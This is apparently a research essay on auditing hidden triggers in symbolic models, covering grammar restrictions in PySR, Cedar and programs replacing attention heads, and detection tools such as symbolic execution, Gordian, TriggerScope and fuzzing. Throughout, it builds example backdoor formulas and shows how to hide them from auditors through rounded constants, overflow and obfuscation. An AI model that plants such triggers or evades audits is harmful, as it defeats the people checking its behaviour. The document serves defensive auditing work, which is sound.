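Requiring higher accuracy eventually takes as much work as testing every input. Suppose the model can be described in at most 100 bits. By a standard bound, about 75,000 random examples are enough to ensure, with 99% confidence, that any such model fitting them all is wrong on at most one input in a thousand. Reducing the permitted error to 2^-32 raises the number to about 320 billion, 75 times the number of possible 32-bit inputs.

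An auditor might train a readable formula to imitate a model and then study the formula. If the model contains a rare trigger, the formula can match the model on every test and still omit the trigger. This omission helps the defender in the game of Christiano and colleagues, because a copy without the trigger is a good guide to what the output should have been. But an auditor who approves the model after reading the formula would miss the trigger, because the two compute different functions.

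Relearning removes the trigger only if the trigger is absent from the training data and the learner is not biased towards models that contain it. ARC warns that learning a new model from scratch may reproduce a behaviour that originally came from ordinary training. A formula search could likewise reproduce a trigger that nobody chose. If the search favoured 3n + gcd(n^17 + 9, (n + 1)^17 + 9) for some data set, it would return that formula for every fresh sample, and all the copies would contain the same trigger.

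## Grammars that leave these operations out, and what they cost

Several languages in use leave out some of the operations that carry triggers, usually to speed up search or to make formulas more readable or more physically plausible. Any protection against triggers is usually a side effect. Cedar, a language for access rules, comes closest to an exception, because its designers restricted it so that software could analyse every rule.

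### PySR's settings

By default, PySR builds formulas only from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with at most 30 nodes, according to its *API Reference*. Users must add powers, sine, floor or remainders themselves, and the *Operators* page advises against adding many operators because the search space can grow exponentially.

Division is already enough for a trigger:

3a + 5b + 1000/(1 + K·((a − c)·(a − c) + (b − d)·(b − d)))

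Let K be 10^20. If a = c and b = d, the denominator is 1 and the output is 1000 too high. The writer can choose c and d freely. For every other pair of whole numbers, the last term is at most 10^-17. The model has 29 nodes, so it fits within the default limit. If the software stores 32-bit inputs exactly, which requires PySR's 64-bit setting, one input pair in 2^64 triggers the error.

PySR prints constants to five significant digits by default. If c is 2718281828, it prints about 2.7183 × 10^9, and an auditor who tests 2718300000 will see nothing unusual.

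A shorter term, 0/(a − c), is 0 except at a = c, where standard floating-point arithmetic returns "not a number" and makes the whole output invalid. PySR's search favors formulas that avoid such invalid values, but it checks for them only on the training data.

In one example from PySR's *Features and Options*, the user limits every exponent to a single constant or variable to keep formulas readable. This rules out 0^abs(a − c), which tests whether a equals c, but still permits 0^a, which tests whether a is 0.

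Users can also limit how deeply operators nest, which PySR doesn't do by default. *Enhancing Symbolic Regression with Quality-Diversity and Physics-Inspired Constraints* (2025) describes a system that allows at most two nested functions or powers, but notes that deeper nesting sometimes helps. This limit blocks hash-like chains, since two nested cubes only reach degree 9 and the MiMC cipher needs 82 rounds of cubing. It doesn't affect the 29-node model, which contains no functions or powers.

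PySR's default complexity measure counts nodes and ignores the length of constants, but a user could define one that counts each digit. Another library, gplearn, instead limits the range of constants, which its *API reference* gives as −1 to 1 by default. Its default operators include division, though, so formulas can still build larger numbers from constants in that range (1/0.001 is 1000).

### Formulas that respect physical units

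Adding a length to a time makes no physical sense, so a unit-constrained grammar requires both sides of an addition to have the same units. It also lets sine, logarithm and exponential act only on pure numbers. The main purpose is to shrink the search. The rules in *Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations* (2026) helped eliminate 71.3% of candidates, most of them before evaluation. *DISCOVER* (2026), which describes a tool with similar rules, also gives interpretability as a reason for them.

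These rules can block a trigger by accident. Boussif, Mahfoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning*, treat every constant as a pure number. If a is a length, their grammar doesn't permit a − 2.5, so a writer can't place a trigger at a fixed length. But the ratio of two lengths v and w is a pure number, and a trigger can use that:

F + F·A/(ε + (v/w − r)²)

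Here F is the ordinary rule. If A and ε are both 10^-12, the output doubles when v/w equals r and changes by at most one part in a million when the ratio differs from r by 0.001 or more. The term uses three constants, the most that Boussif and colleagues allow in their physics benchmark. If F is a product of two variables, the model has 18 nodes, which is within their limit of 32.

Other unit-aware systems block less. *Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations* first divides each variable by a typical value, which gives a pure number that a writer can compare with any constant. PySR lets constants take whatever units they need by default, and adds a penalty of 1000 to a formula that breaks the unit rules rather than rejecting it.

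Boussif and colleagues also forbid nested trigonometric functions, nested exponentials and a function applied to its own inverse. This excludes the nested sines in Laczkovich's undecidability result. But sine may still contain an exponential, so c·sin(ω·exp(b·x)) can be written with nine nodes. This is Yarotsky's formula without its last constant, and it can still fit any finite data set. The ban on √(x²) removes one way to write an absolute value, but √(x·x) does not appear in the published rules.

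Their search assumes that constants follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, so it would practically never propose 2718281828 or 10^-12. A person writing a formula by hand could use either.

### Monotone formulas and limited slopes

People sometimes know the general shape of a relation before they have data. For example, a larger load should never make a beam bend less. *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression with NSGA-III* (2022) lists the usual constraints: the output stays positive or negative, stays between two bounds, or only rises or only falls as one input increases.

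The running example, 3a + 5b + 1000·[a = c], isn't monotone, because the output drops by 997 just after a = c. Replacing the last term with 3·[a = c] makes the outputs at c and c + 1 equal, so the output never falls. After a larger increase, the output has to stay too high at larger inputs until 3a + 5b reaches the raised value. If a monotone model is 1000 too high at one pair, it must be too high at about 33,600 pairs, which raises the minimum density from 2^-64 to about 2^-49. The exception is the pair where a and b are both 4294967295. No larger inputs exist, so the model can be 1000 too high at that pair alone.

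Software can check monotonicity by using interval arithmetic to bound the derivative. The bounds are guaranteed to hold but tend to be wider than necessary. For x between 0 and 1, the derivative x² − x + 0.5 never falls below 0.25, but interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated and gives a lower bound of −0.5, so the software rejects a valid formula. The same check can enforce a limit on slope, although this protection weakens quickly as inputs are added.

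The check can also pass a model that contains a spike. Algebraically, the expression (1 + t) − t has a derivative of zero, but in floating point it can act as an equality test.

A penalty gives less assurance than a check. The guide *pysr configs* shows how to add a penalty that makes monotone formulas more likely in PySR, but it notes that refitting the constants later can undo such constraints.

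### Points scores and additive curves

Doctors use scores with small whole-number weights because they can add them up without a computer. The CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, which estimates stroke risk in patients with an irregular heartbeat, gives two points each for a previous stroke and an age of at least 75, and one point each for several other risk factors. Its inputs are three age groups and six yes-or-no items, so an auditor can print all 192 possible cases.

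The protection comes from the small number of cases and depends on who defines the items. An item such as "patient number equals 2718281828" is an equality test worth one point.

An additive model generalises such a score by replacing each weight with a curve for one input and adding the results, so a reader can plot every curve. Because it never multiplies inputs together, it can't require two conditions at once. If it departs from an additive rule through a spike at a = c, it does so for almost every value of the other inputs. With 32-bit inputs, the density of these departures can't fall below 2^-32, however many inputs there are.

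This limit disappears if the model turns its total into a yes-or-no decision. For example, [a = c] + [b = d] > 1.5 is true only when both tests hold, which brings the density back to 2^-64. A plot drawn from 1,000 points will almost certainly miss even a single spike, so an auditor should read the stored table or formula behind each curve.

### Cedar

*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a language that Amazon Web Services developed for deciding who may do what in an application. Each policy permits or forbids some requests. Cedar allows a request only if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it.

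The published grammar includes equality, inequalities, branches, addition, subtraction and multiplication by a constant. It has no division, remainder, bitwise operations or general loops. The designers chose these limits so that a solver could, in principle, decide whether any two sets of policies agree.

A policy writer can easily add a trigger, such as a rule that permits any request whose reference number is 2718281828. But an auditor with a trusted version of the policies can use the solver to search for a request that one version allows and the other denies. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that the two versions are equivalent if the solver proves that no such request exists. In an example from Cutler and colleagues, a rewritten policy for a to-do list application accidentally stops interns from viewing their own lists, and the solver produces a specific intern's request as evidence.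 Translating and solving such queries took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

Cedar's integers allow a trigger without an equality test. According to Cedar's documentation, a result outside the 64-bit range causes an error, and Cedar ignores the policy. Suppose a policy forbids payments when amount + 1 > 1000. At the largest possible amount, 9223372036854775807, the addition overflows and Cedar ignores the prohibition, so it allows the payment if another policy permits it. The solver can find such cases because the translation covers the language's full behaviour, including errors. Auditors should also insist on Cedar's validation step, which checks that a policy is well formed, because Cedar can evaluate policies that fail it.

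The restriction on multiplication blocks conditions such as [a·b = M], whose triggers an auditor could find only by factoring. But *General multiplication in Cedar*, a proposal on Cedar's website to lift the restriction, says that restricting multiplication confuses users, leads to bugs and prevents some useful policies. Cerbos, a competing product, uses an expression language that includes remainders, division and general multiplication.

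Writers could imitate bitwise operations in Cedar with comparisons and branches. But the published grammar has no way to name an intermediate result, so a hash written this way would be extremely long.

### Programs inside language models

Two 2026 projects replaced attention heads in language models with short programs. An attention head produces a table of weights that set how much information each token (a word or piece of a word) receives from every other token.

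Hayes and colleagues generated functions that compute such a table from the text alone. They produced 1,664 of them, one for each head in four models, for about $150. To compare a function's table with the real one, they summed the smaller of the two weights in each cell and divided by the sum of the larger weights, so identical tables score 100%. With the best function for each head, the average score was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, although an appendix gives 61% and 67% for the first two.

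The researchers then replaced heads in the models with functions, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. Scores on question-answering tests held up until the researchers had replaced 30–40% of heads. Some of these heads mattered little to begin with, since in TinyLlama, deleting up to about a quarter of all heads did no more harm than replacing them.

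These functions could carry any trigger described so far, because they are ordinary Python with libraries for numerical and linguistic processing. A function could return its usual table unless a hash of the sentence matched a stored value. Testing on a sample of children's stories, as Hayes and colleagues did, would not reveal it. A match of 60–80% leaves so many ordinary discrepancies that an auditor couldn't investigate them all. A single head only controls where information comes from, so one trigger might have little effect on the model's output. Triggers in several heads could have more.

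*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) used a much narrower language. Its programs can refer to tokens, their positions and fixed distances between them, and can combine conditions on these with "and", "or" and "not". The task was to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark.

Somani started with a model the size of GPT-2 and removed its normalisation layers, which are hard to analyse exactly. He replaced two attention heads with programs, then retrained only the weights that belonged to those programs. The final circuit had three connections and used one of the programs. Exact calculations proved four properties for all 1,280 prompts on a fixed list:

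- The circuit chooses the correct quotation mark.
- Irrelevant changes to the text do not alter the choice.
- Each connection is necessary for some prompts.
- Small disturbances to the circuit's final internal values do not alter the choice.

The whole check took 67 seconds. The finished model's perplexity was 25.57, about 11% higher than that of an ordinary model trained the same way.

This language can also carry a trigger, because a program can require one particular token in position 5 and another in position 9. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so if tokens were uniformly random, this condition would hold in about one of every 2.5 billion texts. Somani claims nothing about prompts beyond the 1,280 tested, so the proof would expose the trigger only if one of those set it off. However, the language has no arithmetic to scramble the condition, so anyone reading the program would see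 which tokens matter.

The proof also does not cover most of the network. When Somani disabled both selected heads in the original model, the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so other parts of the network could also produce the answer.

His earlier attempts show that rare errors can easily arise without an attacker. He extracted small circuits from the model and selected those that made no mistakes on one set of prompts. On new prompts, one circuit failed on 9 of 256, another on 1 of 256 and a third on 1 of 512.

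### Checking a proposed grammar

The examples suggest a procedure for a designer who wants to know whether a grammar excludes rare triggers:

1. List every primitive, including what it returns for invalid inputs such as division by zero.
2. Write down the range of the constants and how many digits each may have.
3. Specify the number format, and what happens when a result is too long or too large.
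4. State the size limit, and whether a model can use loops or reuse intermediate results.
5. Try to rebuild an equality test, floor and a mixing function within those limits.
6. If every attempt fails, look for a proof of a minimum density, because failed attempts alone guarantee nothing.

One example is a grammar for sensor readings between 0 and 1, recorded to nine decimal places. Its only operations are addition, subtraction and multiplication, and its constants are multiples of 0.001 between −10 and 10. The arithmetic is exact, and each model is an expression tree of at most 19 nodes. Such a tree has at most ten leaves, so every model is a polynomial of degree at most 10.

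A degree-10 polynomial in one input cannot test for equality, because the test would have to be zero at a billion readings and a nonzero polynomial of this degree has at most ten zeros. It cannot reproduce floor either, because floor is constant over long stretches and a polynomial of this degree that takes the same value at 11 readings is constant everywhere. Mixing needs many rounds of multiplication, but 19 nodes leave room for at most nine multiplications. If the ordinary rule is in the same grammar, any formula that differs from it does so at all but at most ten readings.

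An auditor who can detect only large differences gets a weaker guarantee. By the Remez bound, a difference exceeds half its peak on at least 1 in about 231 readings with one input, and 1 in about 53,000 with two. For 95% confidence, about 700 random tests are enough with one input and about 160,000 with two. With five inputs, the number rises to about two trillion. The grammar therefore passes for one or two inputs, but fails for five unless the auditor can compare outputs exactly.

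If the grammar also allows division, with x/0 defined as 1, the five-node term 0/(x − 0.718) is an equality test, since it equals 1 when x is 0.718 and 0 otherwise. The model 3x + 0/(x − 0.718) has nine nodes and differs from 3x at one reading in a billion. Multiplying the test by a similar one on a second input lowers that density to 10^-18, with only 15 nodes in total. The first attempt to rebuild equality therefore succeeds, so the new grammar fails to exclude it. The designer could fix this by allowing division only by nonzero constants.

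### Rules that need the missing operations

Many ordinary rules depend on remainders or equality tests. For example, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that years divisible by 100 are not, unless they are also divisible by 400:

[y mod 4 = 0] − [y mod 100 = 0] + [y mod 400 = 0]

A model without the last two terms is wrong for only six years between 1600 and 2399. An exception this rare looks much like a trigger, but the calendar is wrong without it.

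| Rule | With the natural operation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Leap years, 1600–2399 | three remainder tests, 17 nodes | 194 equality tests, 775 nodes, or a polynomial of degree at least 606 |
| Parity of 32 bits (whether the number of 1s is odd) | one remainder modulo 2 | a decision tree with 2^32 leaves |
| Check digit on a 16-digit card number | one remainder modulo 10 | 15 narrow bumps |
| Blocking one 32-bit account number | one equality test, 3 nodes | a 64-node chain of conditions on its bits |

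The card check in the table is the Luhn algorithm. It doubles every second digit, adds the two digits of any result above 9, and requires the total to be divisible by 10. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) prove that for random digits, knowing all but one of them gives no information about whether the number is valid. An additive model of the digits therefore predicts validity no better than a constant. They also trained a neural network on 10.2 million examples, half of them valid, and its accuracy stayed between 49.3% and 51.0%.

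The same network can express the rule exactly. When a language model set the weights directly from a description of the algorithm, the network was correct for all 10^16 card numbers. For ten other check-digit schemes, the language model built what Bhattacharjee and colleagues call a "comb" of bumps, each covering one whole number. The total in the Luhn algorithm is at most 144, so 15 bumps are enough to mark the multiples of 10. Doing the same for a 32-bit number would take about 430 million bumps. A grammar without the remainder operation can therefore still express small remainders, but in a form that is harder to read.

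Laws and contracts often contain exceptions for named people or accounts. An order to freeze one account is an equality test with very low density, so a model that can't express such a test can't implement the order.

### What restrictions do to accuracy

Restrictions that match the subject can improve results. *Physical Symbolic Optimization* (Tenachi, Ibata and Diakogiannis, 2023) tested unit constraints on 116 physics formulas. With 10% noise in the data, its method recovered the exact formula more than half the time, while every competing method scored below 20%. The method needs known units for every variable and constant, so it is of little use outside the physical sciences.

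Boussif and colleagues scored methods by how much of the variation in the data their formulas explained, with 1 as a perfect score. On the physics problems, their method scored 0.924, compared with 0.893 for Tenachi and colleagues' method and 0.873 for an older one without unit constraints. Two less constrained methods scored higher, but often with formulas containing hundreds of constants. On 12 real data sets, Boussif and colleagues' method scored 0.350, while XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, scored 0.625. These methods also search differently, so the excluded operations may explain only part of the gap.

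Shape constraints seem to reduce accuracy somewhat. In *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression* (2021), the constrained formulas satisfied their constraints but had larger errors on training and test data. The study couldn't determine why, but pessimistic bounds may have excluded good formulas. *Using Shape Constraints for Improving Symbolic Regression Models* (2021) likewise warns that guaranteed constraints may reduce accuracy by narrowing the search.

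A preference for short formulas can itself introduce rare errors. For a physics formula with the factor 1/√(1 − v²/c²), the method of Boussif and colleagues returned 1/cos(v/c). At a tenth of the speed of light, the two agree to within two parts in 100,000. At nine tenths, the correct factor is 2.29, but 1/cos(v/c) gives 1.61. If the test data contain few high speeds, the error will hardly affect the score.

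### Banning an operation or keeping it in a restricted form

A ban on these operations is attractive when it comes with a proof that testing will find any hidden trigger. In the sensor grammar with one input, a few hundred tests are enough, whoever wrote the formula, and the auditor needs no solver. A ban suits smooth relations with few inputs. For calendars, identifiers and legal exceptions, it either makes the correct model impossible to write or leads the writer to use a longer substitute that hides the purpose of the rule.

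A grammar can instead keep the operation but restrict its form, as Cedar does with equality. For example, it could permit equality tests only against constants in a separate list that gives a reason for each entry. An attacker could still add an entry, but the auditor would know to look for it in that list.

A grammar can restrict remainders in a similar way. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger showed that an algorithm can decide any statement about whole numbers that uses only addition and comparison. This is still true if the statement includes remainders by fixed constants, but not if it multiplies unknowns together. The rules for leap years, parity and card numbers all fit within this limit. Bhattacharjee and colleagues took 0.1 seconds to check their Luhn network for all card numbers, by following the 145 possible running totals instead of the individual numbers.

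The designer also has to limit how operations combine, because a decidable question can still take too long to answer. Floor and remainders by constants are enough to rebuild bitwise mixing. Forbidding a remainder or floor inside another remainder prevents this, and the grammar can still express the three rules. But this restriction also excludes the usual formula for the day of the week, which rounds down year/4 and then takes a remainder modulo 7. Allowing two levels of nesting permits that formula but also the function by Boneh and colleagues that combines sums modulo 2 and modulo 3, which may be hard to invert. That function needs a long description, so a limit on total length can exclude it and still allow the calendar formula.

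## Finding triggers when the grammar allows them

An auditor who has the whole formula can run it on random inputs, but can also use software to work backwards from a trigger condition to an input that meets it. Whether this succeeds depends mostly on the operations between the input and the condition. An auditor needs such methods when the inputs are too wide to try every value.

### Symbolic execution on the running example

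Symbolic execution runs a program with unknowns in place of numbers. Researchers proposed it in the 1970s, but Bailey and Nicholas (2025), in *Symbolic Execution in Practice*, explain that it became practical only with modern solvers. For the model 3a + 5b + 1000·[a = 2718281828], it works as follows:

1. The tool sets a to an unknown α and b to an unknown β.
2. At the equality test, it splits the run into two paths. On the first path the test is worth 1, and the tool records the condition α = 2718281828. On the second the test is worth 0, and the tool records α ≠ 2718281828.
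3. It carries the unknowns through the rest of the arithmetic. The output is 3α + 5β + 1000 on the first path and 3α + 5β on the second.
4. It asks a solver for an input that meets each path's condition. For the first path, the solver returns α = 2718281828 with any β, such as 0.

The solver finds this trigger without searching, because the condition specifies the triggering input directly. If the auditor also knows the ordinary rule, the tool can check each path for an input whose output differs from 3α + 5β. On the second path, the solver proves that no such input exists, so the model has no other trigger, which random testing can't prove.

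Each additional test can double the number of paths. The ten remainder tests that located 2718281828 without a long constant can produce up to 1,024 paths. In a short formula, the tool can avoid this by passing all the tests to the solver together as one condition.

The solver also has to use the same arithmetic as the model. In an example from Bailey and Nicholas, a program doubles x and checks whether the result is 12, and the solver returns 6. If x is an unsigned 32-bit number and the arithmetic wraps around, 2147483654 also passes the check. A solver that assumed whole numbers of unlimited size would miss that value.

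Many solvers represent each binary digit of a fixed-width number as a yes-or-no unknown and each operation as a set of logical conditions on those unknowns. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes a few conditions per digit, but multiplying them combines every digit of one with every digit of the other, giving 1,024 pairs. Bailey and Nicholas list products of unknowns and floating-point arithmetic among the conditions that remain difficult. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the hypothesis that 3-SAT, a standard form of the satisfiability problem, needs exponential time. OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and Anthropic published its refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). These results concern how running time grows on very large problems, so they do not by themselves make existing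 solvers faster on any particular formula.

### What stopped the tools of 2017

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *On Benchmarking the Capability of Symbolic Execution Tools with Logic Bombs*, tested which obstacles defeat symbolic execution. A logic bomb is a hidden trigger in an ordinary program, code that runs only when a particular condition holds. The researchers collected twelve kinds of obstacle from the research literature and, for each kind, wrote small programs in which a tool had to overcome the obstacle to reach the bomb. They gave the tools KLEE, Triton and Angr up to five minutes per program.

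| Obstacle | Programs | KLEE | Triton | Angr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic overflow | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Reading memory at a position set by the input | 8 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Floating-point numbers | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Library functions, including sine, logarithm and powers | 8 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Loops | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cryptographic functions | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Six other kinds, such as files and parallel threads | 32 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
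| Total | 62 | 9 | 3 | 21 |

The six other kinds mostly concern a program's surroundings, which a formula doesn't have. The rest have close counterparts in symbolic models.

One program requires i to be positive and 254748364·i to be negative. No integer satisfies both conditions in ordinary arithmetic, but in signed 32-bit arithmetic the product overflows to −2002232020 when i = 9. KLEE and Angr found a solution.

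KLEE and Triton didn't support floating-point operations. Angr solved the two programs whose answers were whole numbers but failed the three that needed decimal inputs. It also failed a separate test of the library function that reads decimals from text, so rounding may not have caused those three failures.

KLEE and Triton failed on the program that called the sine function, and Angr ran out of time. Raising the time limit to 30 minutes didn't change any of the results.

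Loops can make triggers harder to find because each possible number of steps is a separate path. One program repeatedly halves even numbers and replaces each odd number n with 3n + 1 until it reaches 1, so the number of steps depends on the input. A model written as an expression tree has no loops, but a program may have them.

**Cryptographic functions.** One program compares the SHA-1 hash of the input with a stored value. None of the tools could work backwards through it.

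A writer can also create many paths on purpose. In *Code Obfuscation Against Symbolic Execution Attacks* (2016), Banescu, Collberg and colleagues suggest adding a branch inside a loop that reads text. One side of the branch shifts a number left by seven places and the other multiplies it by 128, so both give the same result. A symbolic execution tool must still follow both sides for every character, which makes 1,024 paths for ten characters. A human reader who notices that the two sides are equal can ignore the branch.

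### Helper code from a language model

*Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code* (Bouras and Mechtaev, 2026) describes Gordian, a tool that adds a language model to KLEE. When the solver can't handle part of a program, the language model writes helper code for it. This code may work backwards from the part's outputs to its inputs, or replace the part with a simpler approximation. For programs that build linked data structures, the helper code may instead list a few likely shapes for the data.

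One Gordian example computes b = (a² + 6) mod 97 and has a target that requires b = 42 and a > 20. Gordian replaces the calculation of b with a new unknown, so the solver handles only the two simple conditions. The language model's helper then looks for numbers from 0 to 96 whose squares leave remainder 36 when divided by 97. It finds 6 and 91, and only 91 is above 20. Gordian runs the original program on 91 to confirm that it reaches the target.

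The helper doesn't have to be exact. In a function from a mathematics library, one branch requires |x| ≥ 2 and sin(x)·cos(x) < 0. The solver treats sin(x) and cos(x) as unrelated and proposes values of 10 and −1, which no real x can produce. The helper returns the x that comes closest, about 1.67. The solver then finds the nearest value that satisfies the first condition, 2.0. Since sin(2) is about 0.909 and cos(2) is about −0.416, their product is negative and the program takes the branch. The second condition is easy to meet because the product is negative for about half of all x, but a rare trigger leaves much less room for an approximate answer.

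Bouras and Mechtaev tested Gordian on 53 programs from the benchmark by Xu and colleagues. It set off 50, 49 or 45 of the bombs, depending on the language model, while KLEE alone set off at most 21. An earlier tool that relied on a language model throughout set off at most 35. All the language models in these tests date from 2025, so such a tool could probably do better now.

They also measured coverage, the share of a program's lines that the generated inputs cause to run. On 78 entry points (functions that a user can call directly) of the mathematics library, Gordian covered 90.2% of lines, compared with 70.2% for the best version of KLEE, a relative gain of 28.5%. On four programs that process structured text, it covered 56.1% compared with 26.1%, a relative gain of 115.2%. These figures are weaker evidence about finding triggers than the results on the 53 bombs, because a line can run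 without its trigger firing. The running example, for instance, fits on a single line that runs on every input.

Three of the 53 bombs remained unsolved even with the best language model. Bouras and Mechtaev don't name them, so the score doesn't show how well the method handles hash functions. Of 100 sampled attempts to run part of a program backwards, 45 reached the target. The helper was wrong in 22 cases, its code failed or returned unusable output in 15, and the back-and-forth with the solver never settled on an answer in 18.

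Gordian tries to invert only one difficult part on each path. For cryptographic functions, it prompts the language model for a simplified stand-in, and there is no particular reason to expect an input that satisfies the stand-in to satisfy the real function. Running the original program catches such false solutions but doesn't supply the right one. Gordian can also report that no solution exists when one does, so its failure to find a trigger doesn't show that the model has none.

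### Scanning for suspicious comparisons

A simpler check is to list every place where a program compares an input with a constant. *TriggerScope* (Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues, 2016) does this for Android apps. It flags an app if the app compares the time, the phone's location or a text message with a fixed value, and the result controls a sensitive operation such as network access. The paper's example is a navigation app for soldiers that starts giving longer routes after a certain date.

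On 9,582 apps presumed harmless, the tool had a false-alarm rate of 0.38%, and it detected all the malicious apps in the test set. It also found two unknown backdoors in apps that had seemed harmless. The tool ignores comparisons with 0 and −1 because apps often use these to check whether a value is missing. In a symbolic model, a detector with the same exemption would miss the trigger [a = 0].

A replication had much worse results. Samhi and Bartel (2021), in *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps*, couldn't obtain the original program, so they rebuilt it from the published description and ran it on 508,122 apps. It finished analysing about 406,000 of them, and between 17.2% and 24.6% of those were false alarms, depending on how many antivirus programs had to agree that an app was malicious. In a control test on 11,338 apps presumed harmless, it finished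 analysing only 7,297 and flagged 3,099, or 27.3% of the full set.

Samhi and Bartel brought the rate close to the original figure by removing over 90% of the operations that the tool treated as sensitive. But the tool then failed to flag 70% to 95% of known malicious apps, compared with about 46% before. The original tool's developers saw no significant problem with the rebuilt version, so the gap between the two versions remains unexplained.

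Most of the alarms were about time checks, which ordinary apps make constantly. A scanner also can't determine the purpose of a comparison. One flagged app waits for the text message "zebinjo" because it helps students cheat in exams by passing them answers as vibrations.

False alarms matter less for symbolic models than for apps. An app store has to screen millions of apps, but a twenty-node formula has only a few comparisons, and an auditor can ask for the reason behind each one. Samhi and Bartel also found the tool useful as a guide for human readers. When they examined 200 apps by hand, its output let them locate malicious code in under two minutes on average. Missed triggers are the greater problem. The tests [a = b] and [a·a = 61·b·b + 1] contain no suspicious constant, and (1 + t) − t contains no comparison.

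### Fuzzing one byte at a time

Fuzzing tests a program on automatically generated inputs, each made by randomly changing an earlier one. The usual tools keep any input that reaches new code and change it further. A 32-bit equality test defeats the basic method because a nearly correct input takes the same path as a completely wrong one.

Splitting the comparison solves this. The documentation page *laf-intel instrumentation* describes an option in AFL++, a widely used fuzzer, that turns 16-, 32- and 64-bit comparisons into chains of 8-bit ones. The four bytes of 2718281828 are 162, 5, 176 and 100. When an input's first byte is 162, the program reaches the second comparison, and the fuzzer keeps that input. Trying every value for each byte in turn takes at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 tests, instead of up to 4.3 billion.

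The fuzzer also needs to detect when a trigger has fired, because a well-made backdoor doesn't crash the program. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) compares each run with an earlier run on a similar input. In one example, a modified login tool accepts the password "let_me_in" from anyone. Wrong passwords normally lead to an error message, so a wrong password that instead starts a new process stands out.

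The tool found all 17 backdoors in its test set, seven of them authentic, in an average of an hour and a half. A person had to check about seven false alarms per backdoor. A scanner that only read the code was faster, but it found just four of the 17 and raised 44 times as many false alarms.

To fuzz a symbolic model, the auditor has to compile each test in the model as a branch. Otherwise every input may run the same code, leaving no differences in execution to guide the fuzzer. If the ordinary rule is known, the auditor can compare the model's outputs with those of the rule.

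Splitting works when the input reaches the comparison almost unchanged. It doesn't help with [h(a, b) = c], where h is a hash. The fuzzer can soon find an input whose hash has the right first byte, but any change it makes to fix the second byte scrambles the first again. Tests on small remainders have a milder version of this problem, because changing the value of a to satisfy one test usually breaks the others. A solver or the Chinese remainder theorem can handle all the remainders together.

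### Simplifying mixed expressions

A writer can make a simple formula hard to read by mixing arithmetic with bitwise operations. Banescu and colleagues give a rewritten version of x + y + w, in which ∨ is bitwise "or":

(((x ⊕ y) + 2·(x & y)) ∨ w) + (((x ⊕ y) + 2·(x & y)) & w)

A simplifier can undo this by working from the inside out. The inner expression, (x ⊕ y) + 2·(x & y), equals x + y by the carry rule, and a simplifier without this rule can prove the equality with four checks. Each bitwise operation treats every binary place separately, so the value is a sum of contributions from each place, which depend only on the digits of x and y there. For the digit pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11, the expression gives 0, 1, 1 and 2, as x + y does, so the two are equal for numbers of any length.

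If s is the inner sum, the rewritten formula becomes (s ∨ w) + (s & w), which also gives 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four pairs of digits. It therefore equals s + w, and the whole formula is x + y + w. The same method works for any sum of multiples of bitwise terms, with 2^n checks for n inputs. It fails if the formula multiplies unknowns together. It also fails if the formula feeds a sum into a bitwise operation in a way that doesn't simplify, as ciphers such as Speck do in every round.

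Solvers can often handle a mixed expression without simplifying it first. Banescu and colleagues generated over 5,000 programs that compare a calculated number with a stored one, and measured how long KLEE took to analyse them.

| Operations in the program | Average time |
|---|---|
| Bitwise only | 4.7 seconds |
| Addition and subtraction | 8.9 seconds |
| The same with multiplication, division and remainder | 10.0 seconds |
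| All of these mixed | 11.2 seconds |

They then disguised the arithmetic by rewriting it. In a separate set of 48 small programs, this made the conditions the solver had to handle about 20 times larger. In the larger set, among programs the tools solved within an hour, it slowed the search for the matching input by an average factor of only 1.21 for KLEE and 1.79 for Angr. Banescu and colleagues add that anyone who knows the rewriting rules can apply them in reverse, and that earlier work used solvers to extract such rules automatically.

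Mixing arithmetic with bitwise operations is therefore not enough to protect a trigger. These programs were random, whereas a hash mixes the operations over many rounds that cryptographers designed to resist inversion.

### Ranking the operations

An auditor who can't find the input that activates a trigger may still be able to remove the trigger. In 3a + 5b + 1000·[h(a, b) = c], the auditor can see that the last term does nothing on ordinary inputs and delete it without knowing which input activates it. Banescu and colleagues similarly note that someone allowed to change a program can locate a hash by its well-known constants and disable the check that uses it. This works only if the trigger is separate from the ordinary rule, because the auditor can't simply delete a hash that the ordinary rule also needs.

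The table ranks operations by how easily an auditor with the whole formula can find an input that sets off the trigger. It assumes there are too many possible inputs to try them all.

| Operations in the condition | How to find the trigger | Ease |
|---|---|---|
| Equality or inequality with a visible constant | Read the constant or ask a solver | Immediate |
| Substitutes for equality, such as 0/(a − c) | Ask a solver that uses the software's rule for division by zero | Immediate |
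| Exclusive-or and rotation alone | Eliminate one unknown digit at a time | Less than a second |
| Remainders by small constants | Use the Chinese remainder theorem | Less than a second |
| Digits stored in a long constant | Read out the stored digits | Easy, but takes longer for longer constants |
| Arithmetic disguised with bitwise operations | Simplify from the inside out or ask a solver | Usually easy |
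| Floating-point rounding | Compare exact and rounded results at each step, then solve for the input | Moderate |
| Sine and other smooth functions | Work backwards numerically and check the result on the original model | Moderate for one function, with no general method for nested sines |
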